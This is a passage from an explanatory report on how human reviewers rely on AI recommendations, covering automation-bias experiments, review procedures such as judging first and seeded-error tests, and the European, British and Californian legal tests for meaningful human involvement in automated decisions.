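Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Their suspicions proved well founded, as social workers went on to provide services in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated and in 15% of the others.

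De-Arteaga and colleagues think that several features of the job contributed. The workers had heard the call and could open the original records, which still contained the correct history, so they had evidence missing from the faulty score, as the benefits official does when she telephones a landlord. They also had time to inspect the records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, which new recruits will not have done. The tool did not explain its score, and the researchers suggest that an explanation might have exposed the fault or discouraged workers from looking further.

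This is good evidence that people can resist a wrong score in a real, serious job, even when they need a supervisor's permission to do so. The evidence is limited because most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, and the researchers couldn't vary the working conditions to see which ones mattered. They also counted a score as wrong only if it differed from what the model would have calculated with the right data. Workers might find it much harder to notice a fault in the model's prior, because the records would be correct and wouldn't contradict the score.

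Other experts give AI too little weight, as the radiologists and most of the bail judges did. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly on its own. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that physicians assessing a reasoning model's output trusted a wrong output in 67 cases and distrusted a correct one in 37.

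The type of task may explain part of the difference. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis and in cockpits, where someone could in principle know the right answer. They have mostly found algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, in forecasts of what people will do. The division isn't strict, since radiologists make diagnoses and the Allegheny workers used a forecast.

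The same reviewer can rely on a model too much in some cases and too little in others. An official may approve wrong refusals of routine claims because she has no time to check them, and overturn correct housing decisions because the model once made a bad mistake with a tenancy. Telling her to trust the model less might prevent some of the wrong refusals, but she would probably also overturn more of the correct housing decisions.

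## Review procedures and tests of whether they work

An office can change the order in which an official sees information, the work it asks of her or the number of claims it gives her, instead of telling her how far to trust the model. Some of these procedures helped students and online workers in experiments but did not help doctors, so an office that adopts one also has to measure whether its own reviewers catch errors.

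### Judging before seeing the model's answer

In a judge-first procedure, the official opens the claimant's documents with the model's recommendation hidden. She records an outcome and her main reason, and the software locks the entry. The software then shows the recommendation, and she keeps or changes her answer. The office also has to hide the model's summary, because a summary that omits a hospital letter would shape her first judgement.

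The official who reviews a claim also needs time to read the file. If a long file takes 50 minutes, an official who works 160 hours a month can judge about 190 claims with long files, so an office with 1,000 of these claims a month would need more than five officials.

Judging first is one of several "cognitive forcing" steps, which make people think, or at least wait, before they see an answer so that they don't accept it automatically. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

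When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 27% of the time if they had a forcing step. People without AI picked it 49% of the time, so the forcing steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Across all questions, the forcing steps made almost no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%), which implies that participants lost about as many correct answers when the AI was right as they gained when it was wrong.

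The three steps did about equally well, so a short delay may work as well as writing down an answer, though 199 online workers are too few to reveal small differences. Participants who trusted and liked a design more tended to perform worse, so an office that chooses software by asking staff what they prefer may pick a design that leads to worse performance.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, found a clearer benefit among student teachers at a Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. The AI advice was misleading in half of the scenarios. In one, a student rarely volunteered in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading advice was based on interpreting this silence as a lack of engagement.

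When the advice was misleading, people who judged first had 1.9 times the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.6). When the advice was good, they had 0.82 times the odds (interval 0.60 to 1.13), which could be due to chance or could reflect a real reduction.

#### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested the procedure with a malfunctioning AI in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then revise their answer, while the other half saw the recommendation first.

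The researchers told everyone that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but they chose its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging first did not improve accuracy. In the last block, those who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for the others. With 24 people in each group and widely spread scores, that gap alone could be due to chance, but the difference in how the two groups' scores changed across the four blocks was statistically significant.

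The judge-first group's first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but their final answers became less accurate than their first ones once the AI became unreliable. Participants had often classified the sound correctly, then gave up the right answer when they saw that the AI disagreed. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

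It was often reasonable for them to defer to the AI, given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a doctor classifies 75% of recordings correctly on her own and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that she is wrong and the AI right is 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24, and the probability of the reverse is 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.03. When they disagree, the AI is therefore eight times as likely to be right, and she should change her answer. But if the AI's accuracy has dropped to 50%, the probabilities are 0.125 and 0.375, and she is three times as likely to be right. Making her judge first gives her an opinion to compare with the AI's, but she also needs to know that the 96% is out of date.

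The experiment has limits. The AI's performance declined quickly and in the same order for everyone, so tiredness may have contributed to the results. Participants also had no patient to examine. A slower decline in a busy clinic would probably be harder to notice.

#### Consulting an AI before or after

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared giving doctors an AI's analysis before they worked on a case with giving it afterwards. The 70 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those in the second group worked alone with conventional resources such as PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, a customised version of GPT-4. The system gave its analysis and then compared it with the doctor's, listing where they agreed and disagreed.

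Doctors who consulted the AI first scored 85%, and those who consulted it after answering on their own scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The score without AI was 75%, but this comes from the second group's initial answers, so part of their improvement may come from looking at the case twice. The AI alone averaged 87%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the other group (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

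One reason may be that the second opinion was not independent. The researchers compared the AI's list of diagnoses with the doctor's in 58 cases. The AI listed all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had received the doctor's answers, but in only 3% of the others, even though it had been instructed to disregard those answers. An office can avoid the problem by having the model complete and store its analysis before the official enters anything.

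This trial contained no planted errors, and the AI did better on average than unaided doctors, so following it usually helped. Consulting the AI second raised the score for the diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases but lowered it in 8%. Although the trial is good evidence about the order of consultation when the advice is good, it is weak evidence about whether doctors catch bad advice.

### Why the results differ

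| Study | Reviewers | Quality of the AI's advice | Effect of forcing or judging first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Online workers | Wrong 25% of the time | Helped when the advice was wrong, no difference overall |
| Yan | Student teachers | Misleading 50% of the time | Helped when the advice was misleading, no clear difference otherwise |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Doctors and final-year students | Wrong 10% of the time at first, always wrong by the end | No improvement, possibly worse at the end |
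| Everett and colleagues | Doctors | No planted errors, 87% when scored alone | No difference overall, worse on the diagnosis and next steps |

The most likely explanation for the contrast between the first three is how easily a person could see that the AI was wrong. In the meal experiment, the AI had overlooked an ingredient that was visible on the plate. The student teachers could reread the scenario and find the sentence that contradicted the advice. A faint heart murmur leaves more room for doubt, which listening again may not resolve. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another failure on a task of this kind, in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence and three forcing steps did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. The steps failed most clearly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

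*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, lists cognitive forcing among the interventions with a positive effect, but notes that studies often don't account for task difficulty. The explanation here is still a hypothesis, because the four experiments it fits differed in many other ways.

For the benefits office, it suggests that judging first should help most where the file contains the answer, such as when a tenancy agreement is on page 31 and the model has missed it. It should help less with estimates, such as what a self-employed person will earn next year. The office could require officials to judge first for every refusal and a random tenth of grants, which would also give it a record of what they decide without the model.

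### Warnings and colour signals

A simpler approach keeps the order of review the same and adds a warning. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people classified images of tissue from fictitious patients with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Telling them that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong reduced how often they followed wrong ones more than telling them that 80% were right did. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. But in the experiment that included an unassisted group, people who used the AI made more errors than that group, even when they were warned.

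*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a warning meant to identify the doubtful cases, which a general warning doesn't do. In an earlier trial by the same group, doctors trained in AI had done worse when the AI's advice contained planted errors. In the new trial, 72 physicians with such training assessed six written cases and could choose to open ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

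Half of the physicians also saw a behavioural nudge, a change in presentation that leaves people free to choose. A line at the top gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and each recommendation carried a numerical rating and a traffic light. Lahore University of Management Sciences registered a plan in which three language models would each give a confidence rating for the recommendation. The light would be red if the average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it reached 100%, and orange in between.

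Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The reviewers who marked the answers did not know which group each physician was in. The result is encouraging, but the interval includes both trivial and large gains, and the paper appeared as a preprint, before peer review.

The trial tested the two parts of the nudge together, so it cannot separate their effects. The traffic light may have accounted for most of the effect, because it gave the physicians new information about each case. It resembles a second opinion, but only a partly independent one, because the plan listed GPT-5.1, the model that produced the recommendations, as one of the three raters. The traffic light helps only if the raters can spot the error, and they may spot a mistake that a researcher inserted on purpose more easily than one that language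 models tend to share. An office could test this cheaply by running the rating models on recommendations it knows were wrong and counting how many get a red light.

The two trials also gave people different information: participants in the heart-sound trial had a single reassuring figure that was no longer true, while the physicians in the nudge trial in Pakistan had a signal that changed from case to case.

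### Evidence without a recommendation, and a second reader

An office can also use software that never displays "grant" or "refuse". It lists the documents, flags an income figure that doesn't match a bank statement, and links to both pages. The official then has to reach a decision herself, because there is no recommendation to approve. She still needs access to the rest of the file.

Research on partial help supports this idea only partly. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked even better. It also cites work in which people checked an AI's data analysis more successfully when the software broke it into steps and assumptions they could edit. A benefits model could break down an income calculation in the same way, so that the official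 can correct one wrong payslip and see the result change.

A second independent reader is a more expensive safeguard. Another official decides the claim without seeing the model's recommendation or the first official's decision, and a third settles any disagreement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* also lists second opinions among the interventions with a positive influence. A second reader adds less when both people tend to miss the same errors. If each independently catches 40% of the model's errors, at least one of them catches 64%. If instead half of the errors are so well hidden that nobody finds them, and each reader independently catches 80% of the rest, each still catches 40% overall, but together they catch only 48%.

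The third person is needed because the second reader also makes mistakes. If each official wrongly overturns 5% of correct recommendations, and either can overturn one alone, together they will overturn nearly 10%. The office also has to hide the first decision from the second reader, because otherwise the second opinion will largely repeat the first.

### Caseloads and reasons

A caseload limit sets how many claims an official may receive in a day, and the software stops assigning claims when she reaches it. The office can set the limit by timing experienced staff as they read whole files. At 30 minutes a claim, an official working eight hours could decide at most 16 a day, and fewer with telephone calls and breaks.

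There is little direct evidence for such limits. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, describes earlier findings on time pressure as ambiguous and suggests that its effect depends on the task. The stronger argument for a limit is that none of the other procedures will work if the official has no time to read the file. But an official who has enough time may still approve recommendations without reviewing them properly.

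Under equal justification, the official gives a reason of the same form and length whether she accepts or rejects the recommendation, so disagreeing takes no extra writing. The office could ask her to name the document she based her decision on, which is quick only if she has read the file. At two minutes each, reasons for 1,000 decisions would take 33 hours, about a fifth of her working month, so the office might ask for them in a random tenth of claims.

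The order matters here too, because a reviewer who writes her reason after reading the model's explanation may repeat it, as many of the analysts in Anthropic's trial did. The argument for equal treatment is a good one, but it is about incentives, and the experiments on forcing steps don't test it.

### Loss of skill

All of these procedures rely on a person who could decide the claim without the model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how much this ability matters. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced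 radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience partly protected them from wrong suggestions, and people gain it by making the decisions themselves.

The best clinical evidence that people can lose such skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, cited by Schlicker and colleagues) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points in the adenoma detection rate (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

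The result is hard to dismiss because the doctors were experienced and the patients were real. But the study was observational and did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after the AI arrived. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse.

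People can also keep making a model's mistakes after they stop using it. In earlier work, Vicente and Matute found that people who had used a biased AI went on making its characteristic error without it, on a task that they could do well unaided. To look for this effect again, they took the AI away after 60 images and had participants classify 25 more alone. Warnings reduced the effect. An official at the benefits office who has worked with the model for a year may therefore no longer give an independent second decision, even with the recommendation hidden.

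To keep officials in practice, the office can withhold the model from a random 50 claims a month and have them decide those claims alone. If officials are wrong on 12% of claims and the model is wrong on 8%, this adds about two wrong decisions a month. Delaying the release of any refusal would give a colleague time to check it. The results would also show whether officials' unaided accuracy is falling. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that judging a case before seeing the model's output may also preserve skill, though they did not test this. New recruits need the practice most because they have no earlier experience to rely on.

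### Seeded-error tests

An official can't report how many errors she misses, because she doesn't know about them. Airports have the same problem with X-ray screening. Real weapons are so rare that a screener may never see one, so a record with no known misses is no evidence that she would recognise a weapon.

Airports test baggage screeners with threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun, a knife or a bomb to the live X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, she sees a message that the weapon was fictitious. If she lets the bag through, the software records a miss and notifies her. It then removes the weapon so that she can check the real bag. Some systems instead show a stored image of a whole bag with a weapon inside. The airport can calculate a detection rate from the results, and screeners get regular practice at finding weapons.

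A seeded-error test applies the method to recommendations by placing some that are known to be wrong among the real ones. Suppose the benefits office seeds 50 errors over a month and the official catches 20. Her measured catch rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 54%. If she does equally well on the model's 80 real errors, she catches about 32 and signs the other 48.

If the reviewer also overturns 5% of the 920 correct recommendations, she adds 46 errors, so her review reduces errors only if she catches more than 57.5% of the 80 wrong ones. The whole interval for her catch rate lies below 57.5%, which is enough to reach a decision. On the best estimate, the office issues 94 wrong decisions a month with her review, compared with 80 without it.

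The same test is much less informative about individuals. If five officials share the 50 seeds equally and one of them catches 4 of her 10, the interval for her catch rate runs from about 17% to 69%. Differences between staff on such figures would mostly reflect luck, so a manager could not use them to rank people reliably. For the whole office, a catch rate of 40% after six months and 300 seeds would have an interval of about 35% to 46%.

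#### Conditions for a fair test

The seeded errors have to resemble the ones that the model makes. An obvious error, such as a claimant aged 140, tests only whether the official is paying attention. It is better to use the model's past wrong recommendations, found on appeal or when experienced staff decided claims again without seeing the model's answer. These repeat decisions matter because appeals reveal only the errors that claimants noticed and had the energy to contest. The office also has to include different types of error, since an official may catch every arithmetic mistake but miss every omitted document.

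Reviewers must not be able to tell test cases from real ones. Screeners may come to recognise the images in a small library, and officials would soon notice a claim on last year's form or a claimant with no earlier correspondence. The office can tell officials that it runs tests, which is fairer to them, but not which claims are tests. Some evidence is hard to fake. If an official would normally telephone the landlord, someone has to answer as the landlord, or the test measures only what she finds in the file.

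Nobody should lose money because of a test. An office can insert a fictitious claim or change the recommendation on a real one. These methods resemble showing bag screeners a stored image of a whole bag or projecting a weapon into the image of a real one. A fictitious claim is safer because no claimant is waiting for the result, but the payment system has to recognise and block it. With a real claim, the software has to hold the decision, restore the original recommendation and send the claim for a fresh review before any letter goes out. Someone outside the review team should keep a list of the fictitious claims and altered recommendations, and confirm at the end of each day that all of them have been removed.

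Seeding also probably inflates the measured detection rate somewhat, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. Adding 50 wrong recommendations to 1,000 real ones raises the share of errors from 8% to about 12%. Adding ten a month raises it only to about 9%, but the office then needs five months to reach the same precision.

Finally, an official who knows she will be blamed for missed seeds can protect herself by rejecting more recommendations overall, so the office also has to count the correct ones she overturns. A later section covers similar tests that researchers have proposed for staff who oversee AI agents at AI companies.

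### What to log and when to change the terms

A seeded test measures the catch rate but not why it is low. For that, the office needs a record of each review.

| What to log | Finding that should trigger a change | Change of terms |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement, before the recommendation appears | First judgements are right more often than final ones | Hide the recommendation for that type of claim |
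| Time spent, and which documents the official opened | Typical times are too short to read the file | More staff or fewer claims each |
| Whether she changed her own answer or the model's | Disagreement with the model rises well above its usual level | Suspend automatic decisions until someone finds the cause |
| Reason for accepting or rejecting | Reasons repeat the model's wording | Ask for the reason before showing the recommendation |
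| Later outcome, from appeals and blind second decisions | Overrides are wrong more often than right | Retrain reviewers, or limit overrides to claims where they help |

The first judgement is the most useful entry because it can reveal a failing model before any outcomes are known. Suppose each claim has only two possible outcomes, officials alone are wrong on 12% of claims and the model on 8%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 18% of claims. If the model's error rate doubles after an update, disagreement rises to about 24%, which is 60 more claims in a month of 1,000. An individual official might miss the change, as most of the heart-sound participants did, but anyone who looked at the monthly total would see it. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a doctor under time pressure to detect a malfunction.

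A short review time can prove that nobody read a long file, but a long one proves little, because an official who knows that the software is timing her can leave a claim open without reading it. The office should use review times to set caseloads, not to discipline people.

The contract should set the thresholds before the results come in and state them in terms of intervals, so that one bad month doesn't lead to major changes. It should also send the results to someone outside the department, because a manager has reasons to keep a review that doesn't work. Such a review takes few resources and looks like a safeguard.

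If the official catches only 40% of errors, the benefits office has better options than having her rush through all 1,000 claims. If the model's confidence is reliable enough to pick out 200 claims that contain 64 of the 80 errors, she can spend 48 minutes on each of those instead of under ten on every claim. Even if the extra time doesn't make her more accurate, she removes about 26 errors and adds about 7, so the office makes 61 wrong decisions instead of 94. The office would then have to describe the other 800 decisions as automated. If the contract reserves refusals for people, the office can't automate the refusals among those 800, so it has to hire enough staff to read those files or stop the model from recommending refusals.

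## What the law requires of human review

An office that sends out 800 of its 1,000 monthly decisions without a person reading them has to check whether the law allows it. In the EU, the main rule is Article 22 of the data protection law, the GDPR. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as refusing someone's housing payments clearly does.

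Under the article's three exceptions, an organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A business that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. A benefits office has no contract with its claimants, and people who need the money are hardly free to refuse consent, so it would normally need a law that authorises the automation.

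Without such a law, the office depends on the word "solely". If a signature were enough to take a decision outside Article 22, any organisation could easily avoid the article. European regulators ruled this out in guidelines they last revised in 2018. As Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, the guidelines require more than symbolic involvement, from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, that person should also consider all the relevant data. An official with less than ten minutes for each claim can't do that with a long file.

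### When a score counts as the decision

Sometimes the person who decides works for a different organisation from the one that runs the model. The German credit agency SCHUFA gives lenders a score that predicts whether someone will repay a loan. After a lender turned her down, a woman known as OQ asked SCHUFA about her score. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weightings secret and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

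The European Court of Justice rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. As TLT explains in *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, the judges relied on the fact that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". They also wanted to close a gap in the right to an explanation. If only the lender counted as making the decision, OQ would have had to ask a company that didn't know how the score worked, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her even though it knew.

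According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the ruling also settled that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The ruling did not make credit scoring illegal. The case went back to a court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

SCHUFA passed its score to another company, but a benefits office may run its own model. Later in December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same reasoning to a single public body that used an algorithm to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work. A lower court had allowed the algorithm because counsellors made the final decision. The higher court sent the case back because the lower court had not established how far the prediction determined what the counsellors did.

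Neither court defined "strongly" as a percentage. A percentage alone would be a poor test, because a conscientious official also accepts most of a good model's recommendations. But a high rate of agreement is still a good reason to ask for more evidence of what the reviewer did.

### The Uber and Ola cases

Courts in Amsterdam have considered that kind of evidence in the most detail, in cases that British and Portuguese drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. Its software used dozens of rules to flag suspicious behaviour. Uber said that two members of a risk team in Kraków then made the decision, following protocols that required them to look at facts beyond the software's output.

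In March 2021, the district court accepted Uber's account. In a parallel case, it found that Ola had automated deductions from drivers' earnings. According to UK Human Rights Blog (2021), the drivers' lawyer said he knew of no earlier case in which a court had found workers subject to automated decisions under Article 22. In another Amsterdam case that spring, a court ordered Uber to reinstate a different group of drivers, but Uber had not defended the case, so nobody tested the evidence.

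On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the finding for three of the four drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, it did so because Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and nothing showed that Uber had contacted these drivers or heard their side. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023) quotes the judges as finding that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Worker Info Exchange brought the cases, so it is a partisan source, but BDK Advokati's account agrees with it on the outcome. Uber also did not make clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and gave no examples or figures for cases where the risk team spoke to a blocked driver before deciding.

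The court reached the opposite conclusion about the fourth driver. Uber said it had held a personal interview with this driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed that. The judges considered the interview enough to make human intervention plausible. An interview is useful evidence because it can give the reviewer information that the software lacks, and because the driver can confirm whether it happened. But it doesn't prove that the reviewer was willing to change her mind.

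The judges also treated some small decisions as significant. Uber's pricing system sets every passenger's fare, so its effects add up to a driver's income. A benefits office that lets a model adjust weekly payments by a pound or two at a time could face the same argument.

The drivers won, but Uber did not promptly disclose the information the court had ordered it to. In October 2023, a court told Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

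#### The fine of 2026

In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making automated decisions about drivers and telling them too little about those decisions. Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

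Uber has appealed. It said it had stopped the two practices in 2021 and 2022 and now offers human review and a chance to dispute suspensions, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). Uber also says it never permanently closed an account for suspected fraud without human review, Realtid's *Uber får miljardböter för avstängda förare* reported.

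The fine renewed the dispute but adds little to the test of adequate review, because the authority had no review to assess. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an account by the French regulator that worked on the case, reports that the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". The authority's treatment of temporary blocks is more useful. It counted them as significant decisions because drivers could not earn through Uber while blocked. By the same reasoning, a benefits office that automatically suspends payments during an investigation would probably need human review, or legal authority, for the suspension as well as for the final decision.

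#### The attempt to amend Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law. One change would have made clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new wording moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

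Member states appear to have dropped the rewrite from the Council of the EU's first compromise draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In late May they were still negotiating over the Council's *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). The law stays the same until the Council and the European Parliament agree to change it, so organisations should work from the original article and the SCHUFA ruling.

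### What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

A company can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by showing that a person actually made the decision. The EU AI Act's oversight rules can still apply, because they cover high-risk systems even if those systems only advise. EU legislators separated the amendments to the Act from the rest of the Omnibus so that they could postpone its deadlines before they arrived. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* records a deal on 7 May 2026 and a vote in Parliament on 16 June. The oversight rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products.

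Article 14 concerns the provider, which is usually the developer. It must design the system so that the people who oversee it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar

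Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 27 requires a public body to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and to describe its oversight arrangements in that assessment.

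Article 14 requires the provider to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't require anyone to show that this awareness helps them catch more errors. A provider might claim that a paragraph in the manual and a warning on the screen are enough to comply. In a study by Qazi and colleagues, doctors with 20 hours of training in AI still did worse when they received flawed recommendations.

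The division of duties also lets each side blame the other. The provider can't set the official's caseload, and the office usually can't redesign the provider's screen. A lawyer could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, but the Act sets no minimum. McClune (2026) complains in an opinion article, *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, that the Act requires someone who can override the system, while AI systems penalise that person. According to McClune, the model determines which corrections are acceptable, and the user's only recourse is to start over. Article 26 gives reviewers authority, but it doesn't stop managers from discouraging overrides by judging reviewers on how many cases they close.

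#### Two people for biometric identification

The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum work. That exception could cover many of the uses where a false match does the most harm.

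The word "separately" is the closest Article 14 comes to requiring independent judgement. The article doesn't expressly require the two reviewers to work without seeing the system's answer. If both see the same blurred picture next to the name the software suggested, they may well make the same mistake.

### British and Californian tests

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can define by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

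The same Act made automation easier by letting organisations automate most significant decisions if they tell people, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which matters for disability benefits. For other decisions, the reform relies more on review after a complaint than on review beforehand, so it gives less protection to claimants who don't know something is wrong or don't have the energy to object.

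The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, said in its guidance on AI that reviewers should weigh and interpret the AI's output, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the output.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for more in a report of 14 September 2026, which said that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted by Crick). The committee wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The committee's recommendations do not bind the government.

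California's rules on automated decision-making technology count a person as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. In September 2026, California also banned employers from relying on AI alone to decide to fire someone. The effect of such a ban depends on whether a manager who clicks "confirm" on a list of names counts as having made the decision.

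| Rule | Knowledge | Authority | Time | Independence | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as regulators read it | Competence, and all the relevant data | To change the decision | No minimum | Real influence on the result | The organisation |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Training, the system's limits, awareness of automation bias | To disregard, override, reverse or stop | No minimum, but "necessary support" | Separate checks, for biometric identification only | The provider for the design, the deployer for staffing |
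| UK 2025 Act and ICO guidance | Competence to weigh the output with other factors | To go against the output | No minimum | Active review, more than routine agreement | The organisation |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Enough information to reach an objective view | Crick adds permission and practical power | Crick adds enough time to act | A view not simply shaped by the output | Recommendation only |
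| California's rules | How to interpret and use the output, and other relevant information | To make or change the decision | No minimum | The person's own analysis | In practice, the business that claims a person was involved |

None of the binding rules sets a minimum time for review, although a reviewer with too little time can't use any of the other safeguards they require. The rules also don't generally require officials to judge a case before seeing the model's answer. This may be sensible, since experiments with that procedure have had mixed results, but it means an office can follow the wording of the law even if its officials start from the model's answer every time.

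#### How much a reviewer can change

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues argue in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) that Article 22 and Article 14 take too simple a view of human involvement. They use a concept from the theory of computation called an oracle machine, a program that can pause and ask an outside source, in this case a person, for an answer. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results.

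In "trivial monitoring", the program asks the person no real questions, and the person can only let it finish or stop it. For example, a route planner might offer a driver one route to accept or reject. In "endpoint action", the program asks one question at the end and the answer becomes the result, as when the planner offers several routes to choose from. In "involved interaction", the program asks several questions and keeps working after each answer. The planner might work out the whole trip with the driver, starting with where and when to travel.

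At the benefits office, an official who can only veto the software's award is a trivial monitor. If she can set the award herself, she performs an endpoint action. If she judges whether several documents, such as a medical letter, are convincing, and the software recalculates the award after each judgment, she is involved throughout.

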